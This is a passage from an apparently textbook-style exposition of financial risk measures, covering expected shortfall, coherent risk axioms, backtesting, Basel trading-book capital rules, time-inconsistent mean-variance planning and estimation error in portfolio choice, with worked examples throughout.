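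Expected shortfall must be defined carefully when an outcome lies only partly inside the worst 5%. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) dealt with such cases because practical models usually consist of a finite list of scenarios. *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints* (Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev, 2002) describes the measure in general as a weighted average of VaR and the losses that exceed it. For one bond the weights are 0.2 on the VaR of 0 and 0.8 on the loss of 100. Averaging all losses equal to or above VaR would be simpler, but it gives 4 for each bond, because every outcome is at or above 0, and 102 for the pair, so it has the same defect as VaR.

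### Four axioms

In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four axioms that any sensible measure of risk should satisfy, and called a measure coherent if it satisfies all four. Let L be the loss on a position, with gains counted as negative losses, and let ρ(L) be the capital the holder should set aside to make the position acceptable.

- **Monotonicity:** if L is never larger than M, then ρ(L) is no larger than ρ(M).
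- **Translation invariance:** adding a sure loss of c to a position raises ρ by exactly c.
- **Positive homogeneity:** multiplying a position by a positive number multiplies ρ by the same number.
- **Subadditivity:** ρ(L + M) is no larger than ρ(L) + ρ(M).

Part of the case for subadditivity is that it lets a bank give each trading desk a limit and know that its total risk is no greater than the sum of the limits. Heath complained that VaR does not allow this. If two desks each hold one of the bonds, both can comply with a VaR limit of 0 while the bank as a whole has a VaR of 100. A firm could also lower its capital requirement by splitting itself into two companies, without changing its risks.

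| Measure | Monotonicity | Translation invariance | Positive homogeneity | Subadditivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Standard deviation | fails | fails | holds | holds |
| k standard deviations minus the mean | fails | holds | holds | holds |
| VaR | holds | holds | holds | fails |
| Exponential criterion | holds | holds | fails | fails |
| Expected shortfall | holds | holds | holds | holds |

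Variance fails all four conditions for a coherent risk measure. It is higher for a ticket that pays either 1 or 11 than for a sure payment of 1, although the ticket never pays less. Adding a sure loss to a position leaves its variance unchanged, although the position is now worse. Doubling a position quadruples its variance, while a coherent measure would only double. If a merchant has two equally valuable ships that always sink or arrive together, the variance of their total value is twice the sum of their separate variances, while a coherent measure of the total risk would never exceed the sum of the separate risks.

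Standard deviation does better because no correlation can exceed 1, so the standard deviation of a total is never above the sum of the standard deviations. Subtracting the mean from k times the standard deviation gives a measure that responds correctly to sure losses. But with k = 2, the ticket has a risk of 2 × 5 − 6 = 4, higher than the sure payment's risk of −1. A smaller k does not fix this, because adding a chance p of a gain with no possible loss still raises the measured risk whenever k is greater than √(p/(1 − p)).

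The exponential criterion, with its sign reversed so that it measures risk, fails the last two axioms. With γ = 0.01, one bond has a risk of 6.6, and lending 200 to the same company has a risk of 22.8, more than three times as much. This is arguably a virtue, because a very large position can be harder to sell than a small one, and a loss of 200 may do more than twice the damage of a loss of 100. Later theorists therefore replaced positive homogeneity and subadditivity with convexity, which requires only that the risk of a mixture of two positions be no greater than the same mixture of their risks. The exponential criterion satisfies this condition, and VaR does not. *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* (Föllmer and Weber, 2015) traces this line of theory to the 1999 paper.

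### Coherent measures as worst cases

The main theorem of the 1999 paper is that, when the number of possible outcomes is finite, ρ is coherent if and only if there is a set of probability distributions such that ρ(L) is the largest expected loss under any distribution in the set.

One direction is easy to check. Under each distribution in the set, a larger loss raises the expected loss, adding a sure loss of c raises it by c, and doubling the position doubles it. The largest expected loss therefore has the same properties. For subadditivity, take the distribution that gives L + M its largest expected loss. Under that distribution, the expected losses on L and M are no greater than the largest for each position alone, so the largest expected loss on L + M is at most the sum of those two.

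For the other direction, a position is acceptable if ρ(L) is zero or less. By positive homogeneity and subadditivity, positive multiples and sums of acceptable positions are also acceptable, so the acceptable positions form a cone. A flat surface through the origin separates any unacceptable position from this cone. The surface defines a weight for each outcome, and the weighted sum of losses is zero or less for every acceptable position and above zero for the unacceptable one. None of the weights is negative, because a position that gains in one outcome and breaks even in all the others must be acceptable. Dividing the weights by their sum turns them into probabilities, and the set consists of the distributions obtained this way from all such surfaces. By translation invariance, ρ(L) is the smallest amount of capital that makes the position acceptable, which is the smallest amount that covers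 the expected loss under every distribution in the set.

If the set contains only the original probabilities, ρ is the ordinary expected loss. If the set contains every distribution, ρ is the largest possible loss, which is 200 for the two bonds. For 95% expected shortfall, the set contains every distribution that multiplies the original probability of each outcome by at most 20 (1 divided by 5%). For one bond, the worst such distribution raises the probability of default from 4% to 80%, so the expected loss is 80. For the pair, it raises the probability of two defaults from 0.16% to 3.2% and gives the remaining 96.8% to a single default, so the expected loss is 0.032 × 200 + 0.968 × 100 = 103.2.

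Futures exchanges were using coherent measures before the theory was developed. Their SPAN system sets a trader's deposit at the largest loss the trader's positions would suffer across sixteen scenarios, counting only 35% of the loss in the two most extreme ones. Artzner and colleagues showed that scenario calculations like this can produce every coherent measure. *Coherent Risk Measures on General Probability Spaces* (Delbaen, 2000) extended the theory to infinitely many outcomes.

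The set of distributions comes from the axioms and need not describe anyone's beliefs. The holder of the two bonds can be certain that each defaults with probability 4% and still use expected shortfall. However, decision theorists also use sets of distributions to represent ignorance of the probabilities.

### Minimising expected shortfall

Calculating expected shortfall seems to require knowing first where the worst 5% of cases begin, and that point changes with the portfolio. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, published in 2000, found a formula that avoids this. Let q be the stated fraction of worst cases, and choose any threshold c. Define

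F(c) = c + (1/q) × E[max(L − c, 0)],

where the second part is the average amount by which the loss exceeds c, counting smaller losses as zero, divided by q. The expected shortfall is the lowest value of F(c), and a threshold that gives this value is the VaR.

Raising c by one unit adds 1 to the first part of F. It also reduces the excess by one unit in every case where the loss is above c, which lowers the second part by the probability of such a loss divided by q. F therefore falls as c rises until the probability of a loss above c is q or less. The value of c at that point is the VaR. There, F equals the VaR plus the average excess over it in the worst fraction q of cases. This sum is the average loss in those cases.

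For the two bonds with q = 0.05, the function takes these values.

| Threshold c | Average excess over c | F(c) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 160.0 |
| 50 | 4.08 | 131.6 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 103.2 |
| 150 | 0.08 | 151.6 |
| 200 | 0.00 | 200.0 |

To choose a portfolio, the investor lists S equally likely scenarios, such as the returns in each of the last 1,000 days. In scenario s the loss is

Lₛ = −(X₁r₁ₛ + X₂r₂ₛ + … + Xₙrₙₛ),

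where Xᵢ is the share of the money in security i and rᵢₛ is its return in that scenario. The loss is linear in the shares, but the maximum in F is not. Rockafellar and Uryasev therefore introduced one extra variable zₛ for each scenario and asked for the shares, the threshold and the z's that minimise

c + (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_S)/(qS),

subject to zₛ ≥ Lₛ − c and zₛ ≥ 0 in every scenario. The shares must add up to one, and the investor can also require a minimum expected return. Because the objective rises with each zₛ, the solution makes zₛ as small as the two conditions allow, which is exactly the excess of the loss over c, or zero if there is none. Everything in the problem is now linear, so Dantzig's simplex method can solve it. With 100 securities and 1,000 scenarios, the problem has 1,101 variables.

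VaR has no such formulation. It depends on how many scenarios have a loss above some level, and this number jumps as the portfolio's shares change. A search can therefore stop at a portfolio that is better than similar ones but far from the best.

Krokhmal and colleagues reversed the problem by maximising expected return with a cap on expected shortfall, and tested this on the shares in the S&P 100 index. An investor can also control the shape of the tail of the loss distribution by setting several caps at once, for example one on the average loss in the worst 10% of cases and another on the average loss in the worst 1%.

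Rockafellar and Uryasev recommended the method partly because a portfolio with a low expected shortfall must also have a low VaR, since VaR can never exceed expected shortfall. But the two-bond portfolio with the lowest expected shortfall has the highest VaR in the table, and a bank with a VaR limit would have to reject it.

### Normal returns and fat tails

If returns are normal, the tail contains no information beyond the mean and the standard deviation. Let the return have mean E and standard deviation σ, and let z be the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability q. Then

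VaR = zσ − E and expected shortfall = (φ(z)/q)σ − E,

where φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z. The second formula holds because the average of a standard normal variable over its values above z is φ(z)/q.

| Level | VaR, in standard deviations | Expected shortfall, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.645 | 2.063 |
| 97.5% | 1.960 | 2.338 |
| 99% | 2.326 | 2.665 |

Both measures are then a multiple of σ minus the mean, so an investor who minimises either one chooses a portfolio on Markowitz's efficient frontier, provided a minimum exists. That investor is very cautious. With assets A and B, the mix with the lowest 95% expected shortfall has 23% in B, which is what a mean-variance investor with γ of about 23 would choose.

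For a normal distribution, 99% VaR and 97.5% expected shortfall are almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations. They differ more when the tails are fat. A Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, a common model for daily returns, has far more extreme values than a normal distribution. Its 99% VaR is 2.65 standard deviations and its 97.5% expected shortfall is 2.82.

This gap is hard to measure from data because extreme losses are rare. Verbree and Cherukuri (2022), in *Stochastic approximation approaches for CVaR-based variational inequalities*, study games such as route choice among drivers who minimise the CVaR of their costs. They note that the usual sample estimate is biased but converges to the true value as the sample grows. For example, the bond's true 95% expected shortfall is 80, but an estimate from 100 independent observations averages only 72. A sample with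 four defaults gives exactly 80. Each default fewer than four lowers the estimate by 20, while a fifth raises it by 20 and any more add nothing, because the estimate is then at its maximum of 100.

Expected shortfall is also more sensitive than VaR to single observations. In a record of 250 days, the worst 2.5% contains 6.25 days. If the largest loss had been 20 instead of 10, the estimated expected shortfall would rise by 10/6.25 = 1.6, and the VaR would not change. Rama Cont, Romain Deguest and Giacomo Scandolo argued in 2010 that requiring subadditivity conflicts with robustness to single observations. But a measure of large losses should rise when one of those losses grows, so some of this sensitivity is unavoidable.

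Statisticians reduce the dependence on a few days by fitting a curve to the tail. Extreme value theory shows that, for most common distributions, the excess over a high threshold approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution, with one parameter for scale and one for the fatness of the tail. A risk manager can fit this distribution to the worst 10% of days, for example, and use it to calculate VaR and expected shortfall at more extreme levels. If the fatness parameter ξ is between 0 and 1, expected shortfall approaches VaR/(1 − ξ) far out in the tail. Expected shortfall is then a third above VaR if ξ is estimated at 0.25 and two thirds above it if ξ is estimated at 0.4, so the result still depends heavily on a parameter that is hard to estimate from the data.

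### Backtesting

To backtest a VaR forecast, a bank counts the days on which its loss was larger than the forecast. Over 250 days, losses should exceed a correct 99% VaR on two or three days. Under the 1996 Basel rules, a bank with up to four such days faced no penalty, and one with ten or more had to multiply its VaR by four instead of three. The test was weak, since a bank whose losses exceeded its VaR on 2% of days, twice the intended rate, would still avoid a penalty 44% of the time.

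In 2011 the statistician Tilmann Gneiting showed that expected shortfall is not elicitable, which makes it hard to compare forecasts of it fairly. A quantity is elicitable if there is a scoring rule, a function of the forecast and the actual result, whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true value of that quantity. The mean is elicitable because the average squared error is lowest at the mean. VaR is elicitable because the expression inside Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, c + max(L − c, 0)/q, is a scoring rule whose average is lowest when c is the VaR.

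Gneiting showed that expected shortfall is not elicitable, meaning that no scoring rule gives the true value the lowest average score. If such a rule existed, any two positions with an expected shortfall of 80 would have their lowest average score at a forecast of 80. A coin toss between them would too, because its average score is halfway between theirs. But consider a bond that loses 100 with probability 4% and a sure loss of 80. Over the worst 5% of outcomes, both have an expected shortfall of 80. A coin toss between them loses 100 with probability 2%, 80 with probability 50%, and nothing otherwise, so its expected shortfall is (2 × 100 + 3 × 80)/5 = 88. Variance is not elicitable for the same reason, since a sure 0 and a sure 10 both have zero variance, but a coin toss between them has a variance of 25.

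Some risk managers concluded that nobody could backtest expected shortfall, which seemed a serious objection because regulators were then planning to adopt it. Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel answered in 2016 that VaR and expected shortfall are elicitable as a pair. For a forecaster who reports a VaR of v and a positive expected shortfall of e, one suitable score is

log e + [v + max(L − v, 0)/q]/e.

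For any e, the average of the expression in square brackets is lowest when v is the true VaR, and it then equals the true expected shortfall, T. The average score is then log e + T/e, which is lowest when e equals T. For the two bonds, the correct forecast, a VaR of 100 and an expected shortfall of 103.2, has an average score of 5.64. The average score rises to 5.70 with the right VaR but an expected shortfall of 150, and to 6.19 with the right expected shortfall but a VaR of 0.

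The reply removes the theoretical objection, but expected shortfall is still harder to test than VaR. A forecaster's score also depends on the VaR forecast, and comparing the sizes of rare losses takes more data than counting them. Carlo Acerbi and Balázs Székely had also pointed out in 2014 that elicitability matters for ranking competing forecasts, while a regulator usually wants to know whether a single bank's model is acceptable. They proposed tests for judging a single model that do not require elicitability.

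### Bank capital rules

According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), the 2008 financial crisis revealed that banks held too little capital to absorb their trading losses. The Basel Committee adopted a new framework, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, in January 2016 and a final version in January 2019. Banks that use their own models must now base capital on 97.5% expected shortfall, estimated for a period of market stress, instead of 99% VaR. The two measures give nearly the same figure for normal returns, so the change raises capital mainly for positions with fat tails. Regulators still judge the models by VaR. A trading desk loses permission to use its model if, within a year, more than 12 daily losses exceed its 99% VaR or more than 30 exceed its 97.5% VaR.

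The committee's members agreed to apply the framework from January 2022, then postponed it to January 2023 because of the pandemic. Canada and Japan have applied it, but several larger financial centres have not.

The European Union postponed the market risk rules twice and scheduled them for 1 January 2027, with three years of relief. According to the European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*, the relief was conditional on the European Parliament and the Council raising no objection. In Britain, according to HM Treasury, most of the new rules start on 1 January 2027, and those for banks' own models of market risk start on 1 January 2028. In the meantime, banks keep their existing permissions, so those with approved models continue to use VaR, as Regulation Tomorrow's *Implementation of Basel 3.1* (2026) explains.

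American regulators published a new proposal in March 2026. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected the central bank to finalise its rules by the end of the month (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*).

The European relief also eases the data requirements for estimating tails. A bank may include a price or interest rate in its model only if it can find enough verifiable prices for it over the previous twelve months. It must hold extra capital for anything else, and the Commission found that this extra capital was larger than regulators had expected. The Commission reduced the number of prices required, set a proportionately lower number for recently issued securities, and allowed banks to run the calculation weekly instead of daily. It also suspended the consequences of failing a test that compares a model's predicted profits and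 losses with those of the trading desk, because desks had failed it for reasons other than defects in their models.

Few banks calculate their capital from expected shortfall, even where the new rules apply. They can instead use a standardised approach, in which regulators fix the weights for each type of risk. The Commission describes the use of internal models worldwide as very limited. Bautzer (2026), in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*, reported in October that the relief had done little to encourage European banks to use internal models. Bank of Montreal and UBS, which already operate under the new framework, chose the standardised approach, according to Wood (2026), in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*.

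## Decisions over several periods

The measures of risk described so far apply to a single choice. Most investors can change their portfolio later, so they need a plan that covers each situation that may arise. If they rank plans by mean and variance, the best plan at the start usually includes steps they will not want to take when the time comes. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent.

### A gift refused and then accepted

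Suppose an investor has γ = 0.2, so they score their final wealth by E − 0.1V. A coin toss will give them 10 or 0. If they win 10, they can also take a gift of 4. Before the toss, they can plan to accept or refuse the gift.

| Plan | Wealth after a win | Wealth after a loss | E | V | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the 4 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 25 | 2.5 |
| Accept the 4 | 14 | 0 | 7 | 49 | 2.1 |

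The investor plans to refuse. If they then win the toss, they choose between 10 for certain and 14 for certain. These score 10 and 14, so they accept.

The law of total variance explains the reversal. If X is final wealth and the investor will learn some news along the way, then

Var(X) = E[Var(X | news)] + Var(E[X | news]).

The first term is the average risk that remains after the news. The second is the risk in the news, measured by how much it moves the expected value of X. In the example, no risk remains after the toss, so all the variance is in the second term, which is 25 if the investor refuses the gift and 49 if they accept. Once the coin has landed, the investor ignores the second term because that risk is in the past.

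Planners usually solve problems with many steps by working backwards from the last one. This relies on a principle Richard Bellman stated in the 1950s, that from any point an optimal plan reaches, the rest of the plan is optimal. The principle holds for expected value because the average of the later averages is the overall average. It fails for the mean-variance score because today's score is the average of the later scores minus (γ/2) × Var(E[X | news]), and no later score includes that last term.

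Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) point out in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* that a mean-variance investor who has done unexpectedly well may try to lose money to keep the variance down. If the coin toss paid 14 or 0, for example, the investor would want to commit to throwing away 4 after a win.

The investor refused free money in the example of the ticket paying 1 or 11, but an investor's plans can be inconsistent even without that defect. Suppose that after the toss, instead of being offered a gift, the investor can buy any number of units of a bet. Each unit gains 2 or loses 1 with equal chance, so it has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 2.25.

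| Wealth after the toss | Units in the best advance plan | Units the investor wants after the toss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| 0 | 2.11 | 1.11 |

After the toss, the investor's wealth is fixed and adds nothing to the variance, so they want 0.5/(0.2 × 2.25) = 1.11 units whether they won or lost. Before the toss, they prefer a plan to bet heavily after a loss and hardly at all after a win, because this narrows the gap between the two cases. That plan scores 3.03, compared with 2.78 for buying 1.11 units in both cases.

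### Committing in advance

One response is to choose the best plan at the start and commit to it. In 2000, Duan Li and Wan-Lung Ng found this plan for an investor who trades at several dates, and Xun Yu Zhou and Li extended the result to continuous trading.

Their method replaces the mean-variance score with a utility function. Zhou and Li's lemma, which *The mean-variance portfolio selection based on the average and current profitability* (2024) applies to a stock whose expected return and volatility change over time, says that the best advance plan also maximises the average of

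(1 + γM)X − (γ/2)X²,

where M is the expected final wealth under that plan. This is an expected utility, so Bellman's principle applies to it.

The proof uses the fact that the score equals a + (γ/2)a² − (γ/2)b, where a is the average of X and b is the average of X². The part in a curves upwards, so it lies above its tangent at a = M, which has a slope of 1 + γM. Replacing the curve by the tangent gives the expected value of the utility above, apart from a constant. If some other plan had a higher expected utility than the best plan, it would also have a higher score, which is impossible.

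The utility is quadratic and reaches its satiation point at M + 1/γ. In the coin toss, M and 1/γ are both 5, so the investor who commits has no use for wealth above 10 and would refuse any gift after a win. Because M is not known in advance, Li and Ng solved the problem for a family of quadratic utilities and then picked the one whose assumed mean matched the mean it produced.

### One player for each date

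An investor who cannot bind themselves has to predict what they will do later. The economist Robert Strotz studied this problem in 1955 for people whose way of discounting the future makes them change their minds. *Variance strikes back* (Possamaï and Rossato, 2025), which deals with several such people at once, traces to Strotz both committing in advance and consistent planning, in which a person picks the best of the plans they will actually carry out. In the coin toss, the investor knows they will accept the gift, so the only plan they will carry out scores 2.1. They would pay up to 0.4 before the toss to have the offer withdrawn.

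Later economists treated consistent planning as a game with one player for each date. Each player controls only the decision at their own date and judges it by the mean and variance of final wealth, calculated at that date. The solution is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach. With a finite number of dates, one can find it by solving the last player's problem first and working backwards.

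With continuous trading, each player controls a single instant, so no player's choice has any effect on final wealth. Björk, Khapko and Murgoci (2016), in *Time Inconsistent Stochastic Control in Continuous Time*, therefore let the investor deviate for a short time h and divide the resulting gain by h. A plan is an equilibrium if this rate of gain is never positive in the limit as h shrinks to zero. However, if the limit is exactly zero, the plan may not be the best available. Possamaï and Rossato describe stricter definitions, but under one of them some problems have no equilibrium.

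Suleyman Basak and Georgy Chabakauri used this approach to solve the investor's problem in *Dynamic mean-variance asset allocation* (2010). Their solution covers markets in which the stock's prospects change over time. Investors in such markets hold extra amounts to hedge against those changes, and in a calibrated example the extra holdings were large enough to matter economically.

### Three policies for one stock

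In the simplest model, an investor divides wealth x between a bond that pays interest at rate r and a stock with expected return α and standard deviation σ per year, and can trade at any time until date T. The stock's Sharpe ratio is θ = (α − r)/σ, and x₀ is the investor's starting wealth. The table gives the amount of money the investor holds in the stock at date t if they commit to a plan at the start, follow the subgame-perfect plan, or keep re-solving the commitment problem, each time believing they will stick to the answer.

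| Response | Money in the stock at date t |
|---|---|
| Commit at the start | [(α − r)/σ²] × [x₀ exp(rt) + (1/γ) exp(θ²T − r(T − t)) − x] |
| Subgame-perfect plan | [(α − r)/(γσ²)] × exp(−r(T − t)) |
| Re-plan at every date | [(α − r)/(γσ²)] × exp((θ² − r)(T − t)) |

Only the committed investor's holding depends on current wealth x. It falls as wealth rises and would reach zero if wealth reached a target that changes over time. For example, if r = 0, α = 6% and σ = 20%, a committed investor who starts with 100 and has γ = 0.03 and a ten-year horizon has a target of 182.

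| | Commit | Subgame-perfect | Re-plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the stock at the start | 123 | 50 | 123 |
| After 5 years, if wealth is 60 | 183 | 50 | 78 |
| After 5 years, if wealth is 150 | 48 | 50 | 78 |
| Expected gain | 48.7 | 30.0 | 48.7 |
| Standard deviation | 40.3 | 31.6 | 53.0 |
| Score, less starting wealth | 24.3 | 15.0 | 6.6 |

Commitment necessarily has the highest score at the start. Its advantage over the subgame-perfect plan grows with the horizon, and over twenty years it would score 84.2 to the other plan's 30.0. *Time-consistency in the mean-variance problem* (2023), by Nicole Bäuerle and Anna Jaśkiewicz, reports the same pattern for trading at separate dates.

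But the committed investor gets that score by borrowing to buy more stock after losses, like a gambler raising the stakes to win back lost money. Compared with the subgame-perfect plan, commitment lowers the chance of ending with less than the original 100 from 17% to 8%, but raises the chance of losing everything, or more, from about 0.002% to 1.2%.

The investor who re-plans starts with the same large position as the committed investor, but never makes the later adjustments that would have reduced the variance. This investor ends up with the same expected gain and more risk. If the horizon in the example were longer than about 12.2 years, re-planning would score lower than holding no stock at all.

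Elena Vigna proved that the subgame-perfect plan dominates re-planning up to a certain date, after which re-planning dominates. In the example, the re-planning investor's average score for their own prospects overtakes the subgame-perfect investor's after about 1.3 years. By then the re-planning investor has, on average, gained more from the stock, and the risk they took to do so no longer counts toward the score.

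The subgame-perfect plan is also flawed, because the investor puts 50 into the stock whether they have 60, 150 or a million. Björk and colleagues call this economically unreasonable and attribute it to the constant γ. If γ is inversely proportional to current wealth, the investor holds a proportion of their wealth in the stock instead of a fixed sum.

They also show that the subgame-perfect plan is the ordinary optimal plan for a different objective. When r = 0, that objective is expected final wealth minus γ/2 times the sum of the variances of the changes in wealth over each short interval of trading. In terms of the law of total variance, this objective counts the risk from each piece of news when it arrives and ignores how the investor's later trades will add to or offset it.

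Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz also restore consistency. In their "population version", the decision maker tracks the whole distribution of wealth instead of one person's wealth. For example, a manager might have a thousand clients, half of whom won the coin toss. The mean and variance across all the clients are the same after the toss as the investor expected before it, so the manager still refuses the extra 4 on behalf of the winners. This objective is consistent because it still counts the losing clients, but an investor who has won the toss may see little reason to care about them.

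### The exponential criterion over time

Anyone who maximises the expected utility of final wealth can plan backwards, because expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so risk aversion alone does not cause time inconsistency. In general, they must keep track of their earnings so far, which affect their attitude to further risk. The exponential criterion removes this need as well.

Ronald Howard and James Matheson applied it in 1972 to Markov decision processes. In such a process, a system is in one of several states at each step, and the decision maker chooses an action. The state and the action determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. If the rewards are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, then

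exp(−γ(r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …)) = exp(−γr₀) × exp(−γr₁) × exp(−γr₂) × …

The decision maker wants the average of this product to be as small as possible. Let Wₜ(s) be the smallest average they can achieve for the rewards from step t onwards, starting in state s. After the last step, W equals 1. Before that,

Wₜ(s) = the minimum over actions of E[exp(−γrₜ) × Wₜ₊₁(s′)],

where s′ is the next state. The certainty equivalent of everything still to come is −(1/γ) log Wₜ(s).

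Past rewards enter the product only as a positive factor that is the same for every remaining action, so they cannot change which action is best. The plan made at the start therefore remains best at every later step. In the coin toss with γ = 0.2, the certainty equivalent before the toss is 3.17 for accepting the gift and 2.83 for refusing it, so the investor plans to accept and later does. In the one-stock model, an investor who uses this criterion holds the same amount of stock as in the subgame-perfect plan, without having to treat the choice as a game between the investor at different dates.

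Howard and Matheson also studied processes that run indefinitely. For a fixed policy, the average of the product eventually shrinks by a constant factor λ at each step, and the certainty equivalent per step is −(1/γ) log λ. Suppose a business earns 1 in a good year and 0 in a bad one, and good and bad years are equally common in the long run. With γ = 1, the certainty equivalent is 0.38 a year if the years are independent. If each year has a 90% chance of being like the one before, it falls to 0.10, because bad years then come in long runs.

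David Jacobson took the criterion into engineering in 1973. He studied systems that respond linearly to a controller and to normally distributed shocks, with costs that are quadratic. For example, suppose an object is at distance x from its target. The controller pushes it by u, a shock w with variance s² moves it further, and the cost is u² + (x + u + w)². To minimise the expected cost, the controller pushes the object halfway to the target, however large the shocks are. Suppose they minimise

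(1/γ) log E[exp(γ × cost)]

instead. The best push is then a fraction q/(1 + q) of the distance, where q = 1/(1 − 2γs²). With 2γs² = 0.5, it is two thirds of the distance. As 2γs² approaches 1, the controller pushes almost the whole way, and beyond that point the criterion is infinite whatever they do. Peter Whittle, who extended the theory to controllers that observe the system imperfectly, called this point "neurotic breakdown".

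*Zero-Sum Games for Piecewise Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Golui, 2024) applies the criterion to a game between two opponents in a system that changes smoothly between random jumps. The value from any date onwards again satisfies an equation that one can solve backwards from the end.

These results depend on adding rewards without discounting. Suppose a reward next year counts for 0.9 of the same reward today. Today, the investor treats a gamble that pays out next year as 0.9 times as large, and so judges it as if γ were 0.9 times its usual value. Next year they will apply the full γ. With γ = 0.5, the ticket that pays 1 or 11 next year is equivalent to a sure 2.52 next year if the investor judges it today, but to 2.37 if they judge it next year. If the alternative next year is a sure 2.45, the investor plans today to take the ticket but next year takes the sure payment. The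 plan remains consistent if γ falls by a tenth each year, matching the discount, but it is hard to see why people should become less risk-averse in this way.

### Computing mean-variance plans

The one-stock model has simple formulas, but most Markov decision processes do not. Mannor and Tsitsiklis showed that the mean-variance problem is much harder than the usual problem of maximising the expected total reward, which a computer can solve quickly by working backwards.

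Part of the difficulty is that a good plan has to depend on past rewards. In one example, the first step gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal chance, and at the second step the decision maker can add 1 or nothing. Adding 1 only after a 0 makes the total 1 for certain. A rule that ignores the first reward cannot guarantee this total.

Their main result is that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for solving every case would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. The proof starts from the known hard problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. For the list 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8, the decision process ends at once with probability one half and a total reward of 0. Otherwise it goes through five steps, and at each step the decision maker chooses whether to gain or lose the next number on the list. Because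 the total is 0 when the process ends at once, the variance can be zero only if the five gains and losses also add up to 0. They can here, because 8 + 5 = 3 + 4 + 6. A method that could always tell whether zero variance is possible would therefore solve the splitting problem too.

The difficulty in this proof comes from large numbers. If every reward is a whole number between −K and K and there are T steps, the total so far can take at most 2KT + 1 values, so it can be included in the state. Mannor and Tsitsiklis work with the averages of the total and of its square, which are linear in the probabilities, and approximate the efficient frontier by solving a series of linear problems. But if the plan may depend only on the current step and state, and not on the total so far, the problem is hard even when every reward is −1, 0 or 1.

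Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, offer a method that is fast in practice. The variance of X is the smallest value of E[(X − y)²] over all numbers y, and the best y is the mean. The score is therefore the largest value of

E[X − (γ/2)(X − y)²]

over all y. For a fixed y, this is an expected utility, and one can maximise it by working backwards while keeping track of past rewards. The algorithm starts with any plan, sets y to the mean of that plan, finds the best plan for that y, and repeats until nothing changes.

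In the coin toss, starting with the plan to refuse gives y = 5. The best plan for that y is still to refuse, so the algorithm stops. Starting with the plan to accept gives y = 7, and both plans then have the same expected utility. Xia and Yu call such a value a break point, and there their algorithm also tries the other plan. Refusing scores 2.5 and accepting scores 2.1, so the algorithm switches to refusing.

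Each round improves the score, but the algorithm can stop at a local optimum, a plan that is better only than similar ones. Xia and Yu give a condition under which it always finds the best plan. Portfolio selection over several periods meets this condition, and the result matches Li and Ng's. In Xia and Yu's experiments, the algorithm also found the best plan for managing a queue, but it reached only local optima for managing an inventory.

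All these methods assume that the decision maker knows the probabilities. *Dynamic mean-variance portfolio selection with no-shorting constraints and unknown investment opportunity sets* (2026) studies an investor who does not know how the shares will behave and cannot sell them short. The investor tries random positions scattered around an average, with less scatter as wealth approaches the target. Under the best such policy, the average position is the one that a committed investor who knew the market would hold.

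## Unknown probabilities and worst-case beliefs

The mean-variance rule takes the means and covariances of returns as given, but in practice investors estimate them from past data, and the estimates are always somewhat wrong. A cautious investor can ignore the estimates and split the money equally, or choose the portfolio that does best if the estimates are wrong in the most damaging way. Economists have studied this worst-case reasoning as an attitude to unknown probabilities, and it is closely related to ordinary risk aversion. The exponential criterion and the mean-variance score both equal an expected value under a pessimistic belief, plus a penalty for departing from the original belief.

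### Errors in the estimates

Suppose assets A and B have expected returns of 8% and 12%, but an investor with γ = 4 does not know this and estimates them from ten years of returns. The standard error of each estimate, which is the typical size of its error, is the standard deviation of the asset's annual returns divided by the square root of the number of years. This is 3.2 percentage points for A and 6.3 for B. Daily data would improve the estimates of the variances but hardly those of the means, because the average return over a decade depends almost entirely on the starting and ending prices.

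The best share in B is 20% plus five times the gap between the two expected returns, so the true gap of four points gives 40%. The estimated gap has a standard error of 7.1 points, so the estimated share has a standard error of 35 points, and the investor could easily put 5% or 75% into B. If they know the variances and can sell short, these errors lower their score by an average of 1.25 points a year. Someone who ignores the data and puts half their money into each asset loses 0.1 points a year. The investor who estimates would need 125 years of returns to do as well on average.

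Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, considered the tendency to magnify estimation errors the main problem with mean-variance optimisation. The rule favours assets with high estimated returns and low estimated risks, and these are often assets whose returns are overestimated or whose risks are underestimated. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, give an extreme example of two assets, each with an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and a correlation of 0.99. The portfolio with the most return per unit of risk holds half of each. If the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the rule puts 635% of their money into it and sells short 535% in the other. The investor expects to earn 14.4%, but the true expected return is still 8% and the standard deviation is 25.9%.

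A ban on short sales makes this error almost harmless, because the investor then puts everything into the first asset, which is nearly identical to the second. DeMiguel and colleagues show that the ban has the same effect as raising the estimated return of each asset the investor would otherwise sell short. In the example, it raises the second asset's estimate from 8% to 8.91%, the level at which the investor would hold none of it even without the ban. Mark Kritzman argued in 2006 that the charge of "error maximization" was hype, and Michaud (2019) disputed this in a comment on Kritzman's paper.

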